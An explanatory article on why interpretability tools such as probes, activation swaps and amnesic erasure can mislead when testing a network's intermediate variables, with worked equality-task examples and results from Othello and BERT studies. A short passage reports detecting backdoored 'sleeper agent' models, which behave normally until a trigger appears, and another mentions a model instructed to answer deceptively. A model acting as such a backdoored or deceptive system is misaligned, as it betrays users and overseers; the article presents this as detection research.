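# Why probing classifiers, activation patching and related tools struggle to test hypotheses about a neural network's intermediate variables

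## What a hypothesis about an intermediate variable claims

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. Training sets the numbers in that series automatically, so nobody writes down how the finished network reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, often suspect that a network computes some quantity, called an intermediate variable, on the way to its answer. To test this, they train small classifiers on the network's internal numbers, delete information from those numbers, or copy them from one run into another. Any of these tests can support a false hypothesis or count against a true one.

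Suppose a language model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It may have first worked out "Texas" and then the capital of Texas, or training may have left it with a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The answer is the same either way, but such differences can have consequences. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that refuses a request, which may be responding to toxicity or merely to the mention of a particular demographic group. They expect a refusal that depends on toxicity to carry over to new requests much more safely.

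### Layers, activations and components

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the results and applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each entry in the list is a neuron. Activations change with the input, while weights stay the same. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In the simplest design, the feed-forward network or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each layer passes its output only to the next.

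Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. A typical layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, and later layers take the sum as input. A component is any part, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, whose output researchers can record and replace.

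Any activation divides a network into two parts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls the part that produces the activation the upstream system and the part that turns it into an output the downstream system. A hypothesis about an intermediate variable is a claim about what the upstream system encodes in the activation and how the downstream system uses it.

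### A small task with three explanations

Language models are large and their methods mostly unknown, so researchers often try out their tools on small tasks with obvious solutions. One of these is hierarchical equality. The input is four symbols, and the output is

y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

The answer is true if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. With different letters for different symbols, (a,a,b,b) and (a,b,c,d) are true and (a,b,c,c) is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this kind of problem to 1983 work by the psychologist David Premack. Solving it requires judging a relation between relations, and psychologists have used it as a test of abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not.

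For a neural network, each symbol is a short list of random numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used four numbers per symbol and a network with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, evaluated their network on symbols that had not appeared in training, so memorising particular pairs would not have helped it. Both teams considered the same three accounts of what a hidden layer might carry:

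- Both equalities. The layer carries whether x1 = x2 and whether x3 = x4, and later layers only have to compare the two.
- Only the left equality. The layer carries whether x1 = x2, and later layers handle the right pair and the final comparison together.
- A copy of x1. The layer passes on the first symbol, and later layers do all the comparing.

Each of these algorithms gives the correct answer on every input. Testing the network's answers therefore cannot show which one it uses, so a researcher has to look inside the network.

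The first two accounts can both fit the same network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an operation called marginalisation, which removes a variable from an algorithm and connects its inputs directly to whatever depended on it. Removing the right equality this way from the account with both equalities gives the account with only the left one. So a network that computes both equalities also fits the second account, if "only" just means that the account leaves out the right equality. The two accounts conflict if "only" means that the layer still holds x3 and x4 uncompared.

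It helps to see a network for which the right account is known. Geiger, Harding and Icard built one by hand. Let each symbol be 0 or 1, and let the first hidden layer have four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 match, h1 and h2 are both zero, and if they differ, one of them is positive. The pair (h1, h2) therefore carries the left equality, in a code where equal numbers mean "match". The pair (h3, h4) does the same for the right, and later layers compare the results. But h1 alone does not carry the left equality, since it is zero for both the matching pair (0,0) and the mismatched pair (0,1). A hypothesis therefore has to say where the network carries a variable and in what code, as well as naming the variable. Researchers use the term "alignment map" for the function that specifies the place and the code. Finding one is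 much harder in a trained network, because training tends to spread several variables over the same neurons.

### Four claims in one sentence

"This layer computes whether x1 = x2" sounds like one statement. It contains at least four:

1. The activation at a named place encodes whether x1 = x2.
2. The network has computed this value, there or earlier, from x1 and x2.
3. Later layers use the value.
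4. They use it in the stated way: they compare it with the right equality and answer "true" when the two agree.

Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for the next, and this confusion causes much of the difficulty in testing hypotheses with these tools.

A network can encode a value without having computed it. The four input symbols already determine whether x1 = x2, so a powerful enough classifier could recover the left equality from the raw input alone. Likewise, if the question about Dallas mentioned Texas, the model's activations could encode "Texas" without the model having inferred it. The value may also come from the wrong inputs. If the left pair matches in a set of examples exactly when the right pair does not, a neuron that responds to x3 and x4 will look like a detector for the left equality. Some designs rule this out. *Relational reasoning and generalization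 using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network that applies one equality module three times, to the left pair, to the right pair and to the two results. The module's output for the left pair can depend only on that pair. In an ordinary feed-forward network, this isn't guaranteed, because every neuron in the first hidden layer can receive all four symbols.

A network can also compute a value that has no effect on its answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person then categorises the object. The rest carries the information, but there is no sign that it contributes to the behaviour.

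Showing that part of a network matters does not show what it does. Hu and colleagues point out that briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, whereas permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. The equality task allows a more specific test. If an experimenter changes the left equality from "match" to "no match", the answer should go from false to true when the right pair does not match, and from true to false when it does. A component that merely pushed the network towards "true" would get only one of these cases right.

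Harding divides the claim differently, proposing three criteria for saying that an activation represents a property: it bears information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activation can in principle misrepresent the property. The first two correspond to encoding and use in the list above. The third is meant to explain mistakes. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if the false value leads to it in the expected way, so the criterion is close to the claim about how later layers use the variable. Harding has no separate criterion for where the value came from, but one is needed here because the hypothesis is about a step in a computation.

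Looser standards are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) would accept that a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it. This standard covers encoding and use, but a neuron could meet it while playing any of many different roles in the computation. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale of six levels, from the presence of a feature in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful classifier near the bottom and require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top.

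### Swaps that separate the rivals

A good test of a hypothesis must be able to fail, and it must give a different result if a rival hypothesis is true. In the base input (a,a,b,c), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is false. We run the network on this input, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those that a source input, (d,d,e,e), produced there.

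The two accounts predict opposite results, although the network's inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them. If the place carries the left equality, "match" replaces "match", so the answer stays false. If the place carries x1, the symbol d replaces a, and later layers compare d with a, which don't match. Since b and c don't match either, the two pairs now agree and the answer becomes true.

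This swap is not enough by itself. The hypothesis about the left equality predicts no change, and there would also be no change if later layers ignored the place altogether. A second source, (a,d,e,e), deals with that possibility:

| What the place carries | Answer after a swap from (d,d,e,e) | Answer after a swap from (a,d,e,e) |
|---|---|---|
| The left equality | false | true |
| A copy of x1 | true | false |
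| Nothing that later layers use | false | false |
| Copies of both x1 and x2 | false | true |

Together the two swaps distinguish the left equality from a copy of x1 and from a place with no effect, but not from the last row. Copying both symbols also copies the relation between them, so a place that holds x1 and x2 uncompared will pass every swap test for the left equality. A further test is to look for a smaller part of the place that behaves like x1 alone. If the network has already compared the symbols and kept only the result, there should be no such part. Geiger and colleagues ran this check on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that what had looked like a variable for the relation between two words could be split into a record of each word.

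The same check can distinguish the hypothesis that both equalities have been computed from the hypothesis that the right pair has not yet been compared. Copying the right equality from (d,d,e,e) into (a,a,b,c) makes the answer true, while copying only x3 leaves it false because e does not match c.

Many swaps are uninformative. Copying an entire hidden layer of a feed-forward network always yields the source's answer, whatever the layer carries, because later layers receive nothing else. Swapping only part of a layer can be uninformative too. Suppose that half of the sources have a matching left pair and that base and source never share a symbol. Copying x1 then always leaves a mismatched left pair, and copying the left equality has the same effect when the source's left pair differs. The two accounts therefore predict the same answer on half of all swaps. A researcher who tested for the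 left equality at a place that really carried x1 would see the answer they predicted half the time, or every time if they used only sources whose left pairs differ.

That last outcome is a false positive, in which a false hypothesis passes a test. A false negative is a true hypothesis that fails one, often because of a wrong guess about where the variable is stored or how it is encoded. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network with two hidden neurons that answers "true" exactly when both of its inputs are true. The obvious hypothesis is that each neuron carries one input. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping the first neuron should make the answer true, but it stays false. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, because the network stores them along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' own. When the swap is repeated along the first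 of these rotated axes, the answer becomes true, as the algorithm predicts. The network did carry both variables, so the failed swap was evidence only against the guess that each had its own neuron.

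## Probing classifiers and what decoding a variable shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher suspects that the second hidden layer of the equality network encodes whether x1 = x2. Testing this with a probe takes four steps:

1. Generate many inputs and label each one "match" or "no match" according to its left pair.
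2. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay fixed, run it on every input and record the second layer's activation.
3. Train a classifier on part of the data to predict the label from the activation alone.
4. Score the classifier on the remaining inputs.

The simplest choice is a linear probe. For an activation h, it computes

p(match) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each neuron, b is a single number, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b. With more than two labels, the probe has a row of weights for each label. In the hand-built network, w = (−1, −1, 0, 0) and b = ½ separate the two labels, because the sum inside the brackets is ½ when h1 and h2 are both zero and −½ when one of them is 1. A non-linear probe is usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers.

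In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical properties in the lists of numbers that stand for words. Probing soon became a standard tool, and researchers often took a high score as a sign that a model had learned the property, or even that the model relied on it.

A high score supports only the first of the four claims, that the activation encodes the variable. As Belinkov points out, training the probe is a separate step that doesn't involve the network's own task. The procedure also doesn't involve the later layers, so it cannot show that they use the value. The next section describes models that seem to ignore values a probe can decode. Probing also cannot show that the network computed the value, because the probe may have computed it instead.

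### When the probe does the computing

Because the input already determines whether x1 = x2, a strong enough probe can recover the answer from any layer that represents different symbols differently. For example, a layer might only pass on x1 and x2, each a list of four numbers. A probe with eight hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) for each of the four entries and add up the results, giving a total that is zero exactly when the symbols match. This probe will score perfectly on a network that hasn't compared the symbols, because the probe itself performs the comparison that the hand-built network performs in its first layer.

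A linear probe cannot do this. If each symbol is 0 or 1, its score for a pair is s(x1, x2) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b, and so

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

since both sides equal w1 + w2 + 2b. To separate the pairs, the probe would need positive scores for the two on the left and negative scores for the two on the right, which is impossible. If a linear probe fails on the raw input but succeeds on a hidden layer, the layers in between must have done the non-linear part of the work. That is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although it does not show that training taught the network to do this work, because even a randomly initialised layer can do some of it.

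A weak probe can miss a variable that the network encodes. Suppose the variable is whether two bits, x1 and x2, match, and one number in the residual stream holds x1 − x2, which is 0 for a match and 1 or −1 for a mismatch. A linear probe on that number has a single threshold, so it cannot separate 0 from both 1 and −1, and it classifies at most three of the four possible pairs correctly. Yet the next layer needs only two ReLU neurons to compute whether the bits match. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore evidence only against a linear encoding.

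When a linear probe fails to decode a variable, researchers can try a stronger probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe for a depth variable scored 0.560 in the second layer of a transformer, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525, so linearity was evidently not why the first probe failed. A different non-linear probe might still succeed, so these failures make it less likely that the layer encodes the variable but don't rule it out.

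### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or adjective. They probed ELMo, a language model whose activation for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

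| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than twenty points on random tags. Its success with real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons restored much of its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

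Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Earlier studies had also found higher scores on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the word is a strong clue to its tag.

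However, a control task of this kind can detect a probe that memorises labels, but not one that computes the answer itself. Suppose a researcher gives each pair of symbols in the equality task a random label and then tests the probe on new symbols. No probe can do better than 50%, because the new labels are unrelated to the old ones. The eight-neuron probe that compares the symbols itself would get 100% on the real labels, and so would have the highest possible selectivity. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words, and that how to apply it to whole sentences is less clear.

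*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The reason is a conflict in its results for a method that extracts tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

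### Amount of information and ease of reading it

Should researchers restrain their probes at all? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that they should not. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation R is known. The difference between them is the information R carries about T. A probe's average prediction loss puts an upper limit on H(T | R), and hence a lower limit on that information. Better probes give tighter limits, so Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher should always use the best one available. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

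Their argument implies that if every input produces a different activation, the activation carries exactly as much information about the label as the input does, because it determines the input. When half of all left pairs match, every such layer of an equality network therefore holds exactly one bit about whether x1 = x2, and we can work this out without training a probe. Information about the input is lost when different inputs produce the same activation. In the hand-built network, (0,0) and (1,1) both give h1 = h2 = 0, so no probe on these two neurons could tell which symbol the matching pair contained. Pimentel and colleagues consider such exact collisions extremely unlikely in a language model.

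Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless ran experiments in eleven languages, comparing BERT, a transformer from 2018, with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every context. BERT's activation determines the word, so it must carry at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText does. For English, the initial uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits, and the probes reduced it to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the languages, the estimated information was the same for BERT as for fastText or slightly lower, and a lower value is impossible for the true amount of information. The probes had limited data to learn from, so the estimates partly reflected how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define and measure ease of extraction.

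When testing a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, it matters how easily the variable can be decoded, because the network's later layers also have limited computational capacity and can't use information that only an enormous decoder could recover.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) evaluates a probe by how few bits are needed to send the labels with its help. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send Bob that label in −log2 p bits. This is one bit when the probe gives the correct label a probability of one half, and almost zero when the probe is confident and correct. Bob also needs the probe, and there are two ways to include it in the total number of bits.

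The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − Eβ[Σ log2 p(label | activation)]

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over the weights before training, and training produces a new distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the change from α to β. It is small if the probe is simple or its weights need not be exact. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels.

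The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t1 log2 K − Σ log2 pi(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

Here t1 is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pi is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 match labels, divided into blocks that end at the 10th, 100th and 1,000th labels. If a probe on one layer is near-perfect after ten examples, the total is little more than 10 bits. If a probe on another layer is still at chance after ten examples but near-perfect after a hundred, the total is about 100 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the variable is much easier to learn from the first layer.

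Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging test with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode the random tags better. The variational code, however, was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. For the next layer up, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. When they tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer, the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, even though accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight.

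A code length is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the type of probe and on the data, and no particular number of bits separates an encoded variable from one that is not encoded. In the equality task, a small probe can also compare two copied symbols itself, so the code for the left equality may be fairly short even where the network has not compared them. Researchers therefore need to compare the code length with that for the raw input or an earlier layer. The fall from 163 to 85 kilobits is such a comparison, and it is better evidence about ELMo's processing than either figure alone.

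### Baselines that start from the input

A more direct check is to measure how well someone could reconstruct the property without the network. For the left equality, one could simply train the same probe on the four symbols. If the probe does as well on the symbols as on the hidden layer, its accuracy on the hidden layer is no evidence that the network has compared anything.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a different control. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the start, the finish and the commands, but no positions in between. A probe for those positions might work them out itself from the start and the commands, instead of reading them from the transformer. Jin and Rinard therefore compared it with probes for the positions the robot would pass through if the commands had different meanings. If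 the probe did all the work itself, it should do about as well with the false meanings as with the true ones, so an advantage for the true meanings points to something the transformer learned in training. This inference assumes that the false meanings are no harder to decode than the true ones. The assumption must hold both when each probe's labels match the meanings used to train the transformer and when they don't. Jin and Rinard found evidence that the transformer represented the positions.

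The same idea would work for equality. A researcher could add inputs in which x2 is x1 with its four numbers reversed, and train a second probe to detect those. Given copies of the symbols, an eight-neuron probe can learn either relation equally easily. In a layer where the network has already compared x1 with x2, equality should be easier to decode than reversal. But this control requires an alternative rule of equal difficulty, which is hard to find for natural language.

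*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily a prompt can reveal the property a probe is meant to detect. A language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read the rules of a maze-like graph and picked one of two opening moves. Sion tested whether the model's activation just before the answer encoded the path it was about to reject. The first target was the end of that path, but in all 300 pilot graphs this was the place with the lowest reward in the prompt, so it could be found without following a path. Sion then changed the target to the second place along the path, which was one of six candidates.

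The final test used 293 pairs of related graphs and counted a pair as a success only if the answers for both graphs were right. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, roughly the rate expected from guessing. A baseline that used no activations, only seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, succeeded on 19.5%.

Sion then noticed that a decoder could take another shortcut by identifying the place on the chosen path and working out the other place by elimination. To block this, Sion built pairs of graphs with the same choice and identical activations for the candidate places, but different correct answers. A decoder that relied only on the choice and those activations would give the same answer for both graphs, so it would be right half the time. The actual score was 52.1%, which is statistically compatible with chance.

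These results don't show that the model ignored the rejected path. Sion found that the first probe represented the candidates too poorly to recover even some labels printed in the prompt. A good score would also have called for caution, because a baseline rules out only the shortcuts its designer thought of.

### Labels that track something else

Even a well-chosen probe may detect the wrong property if that property is correlated with the probe's labels. Suppose the right pair matches in 90% of the inputs to the equality network. The final answer is then the same as the left equality 90% of the time, so a probe that detects only the final answer will still be 90% accurate. In this case, the correlation is easy to remove by making the right pair match in half the inputs, independently of whether the left pair matches.

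Natural data are harder to balance. Hewitt and Liang found that their non-linear probe often tagged the "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They suspected that the probe had combined two separately detected features, a proper name and a plural ending. If so, the probe partly constructed the tag itself instead of just reading it from the network's representation.

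When researchers know which property might interfere, they can control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The real probes' performance therefore depended on more than position, though some other correlate could still explain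 the rest.

### The Othello board

Labels can also describe the right property in the wrong terms. The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves. The model was not given the board or the rules, yet after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The hypothesis was that it computed the state of the board as an intermediate step.

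Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which was not much better than they did on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the transformer represented the board and that the representation appeared to be non-linear.

They also tested whether the transformer used the board state. Starting from a middle layer, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a changed disc on one square, and then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing and illegal moves. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

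A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same transformer with different labels. They replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes now did better than the non-linear ones had done:

| Probe | Accuracy after layer 1 (%) | After layer 4 (%) | After layer 6 (%) |
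|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The equality task explains why, since working out a disc's colour also means checking whether two variables agree. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a disc is black if it is mine and it is Black's turn, or if neither is true. As the sums above showed, a linear probe can't do this check on two separate variables, but a non-linear probe can. The non-linear probes were probably doing part of the computation themselves, and their success made the transformer's encoding of the board look more complicated than it was.

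The new labels also allowed simpler edits. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer to change a square from "yours" to "mine". This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the direction for "empty" to remove a disc left 0.02 errors.

The earlier edits had worked almost as well with the less natural labels. The player to move is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc from white to black always changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Both descriptions predict the same legal moves after the edit. So the first experiment was good evidence that the transformer used the state of the board, but it could not show whether the transformer represented discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

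Other papers have supported the new description. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear accuracies of up to 99.5% with the same labels, and points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied other methods to a range of language models and again found evidence of an internal board.

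The board explains only part of how the transformer chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This could not happen if the transformer always computed the complete board first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for positions with few empty squares. Editing the transformer's internal representation of the board still changed its moves as intended late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and these simpler methods.

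### Where probes are useful

Probes take little compute, so researchers can use them to scan every layer of a model for a property before attempting a more demanding experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends them mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. The Othello researchers followed this pattern and also used the probes to find the directions for their interventions.

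Some purposes require only the first claim. A company that wants to know whether a model's activations reveal a user's sex or religion has reason to worry if a probe can decode either, whether or not the model uses it. A probe can also detect dangerous behaviour without anyone knowing what the later layers do with the signal. The survey describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the average difference between its activations for the answers "yes" and "no". This direction separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The survey nevertheless warns against judging a model safe on probe results, and a probe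 that detects nothing may simply be measuring the wrong thing.

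## Erasing a variable to see whether the model uses it

A probe can decode a value that the network has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. One network was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it tell one pair from another. Ravichander and colleagues trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense.

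The probe scored 82.8% on the network that had no use for tense and 82.9% on the one that did, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors both networks started with. When training started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to about 63% but remained almost equal.

A simpler experiment had the same outcome. The networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, had an extra "c" somewhere after the first letter. The "c" did not affect the correct answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller activations, so a network with spare capacity may keep irrelevant details of its input.

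A probe may also mix features that the model uses with features that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

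Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the second ranking already estimates their effect on the answer. The probe's ranking also left out how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe flipped 17.6% of the answers, so some of the mismatch came from using the probe's weights alone.

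Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that probes and interventions disagreed in models trained on both text and images. They subtracted a model's average activation for images from its average for text, then removed the resulting direction while the model solved problems stated only in words. In BAGEL, which has separate routes for generating and understanding images, removing the generation route's direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on logic tasks. A probe using only the understanding route's direction reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above that of random directions, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

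Such a negative result applies only to the direction the researchers removed. In another model, Chameleon-30B, removing a direction estimated from the stored token vectors or from artificial sequences had no effect in any of 19 settings. Zhang and colleagues then estimated the direction again by passing real images through the model's own input system. Removing this new direction from the middle layers lowered the score on the spatial task by 33.2 points more than the score on the logic task.

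### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this kind of test into a general procedure. If a model needs a property for its task, erasing the property should make the model worse at the task. For the erasure they used iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced as a way to hide attributes such as gender from classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

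1. Train a linear probe for the property on recorded activations.
2. Remove each activation's component along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure its performance.

For a probe with weights w, the second step replaces the activation h with

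h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h′ is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. One round is rarely enough, because other directions often predict the property too. If the property has more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

In the hand-built equality network, (h1, h2) is (0,0) when the left pair matches and (1,0) or (0,1) when it doesn't. A probe that weights both neurons equally can detect a match. Erasing its direction leaves (0,0) unchanged but turns the other two activations into (½,−½) and (−½,½). If both kinds of mismatch are equally common, no linear probe can then do better than guessing. A later layer that adds h1 and h2 always gets zero, as if the left pair matched, so the network is right only half the time. Here the erasure correctly shows that the network needs the left equality. But a later layer that applied ReLU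 to each neuron before adding them would get 0 for a match and ½ for a mismatch, so it could still use the left equality.

Almost any large edit harms a model, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also restored the erased information by attaching a code for the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the final word-prediction step to use it. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage; otherwise, the erasure must have removed something else the model needed.

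They applied all this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. BERT's task was to identify each word in a sentence. The input included the word, so accuracy before any erasure was high, at 94.1% on the data for the first three properties below and 94.0% on the data for the rest.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After handing labels back (%) |
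|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The probes decoded phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet erasing the boundaries did not hurt word prediction, which shows only that BERT's final step did not rely on them. When BERT predicted hidden words, the same erasure lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, and erasing boundaries from some middle layers did more harm. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in later layers without using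 them there.

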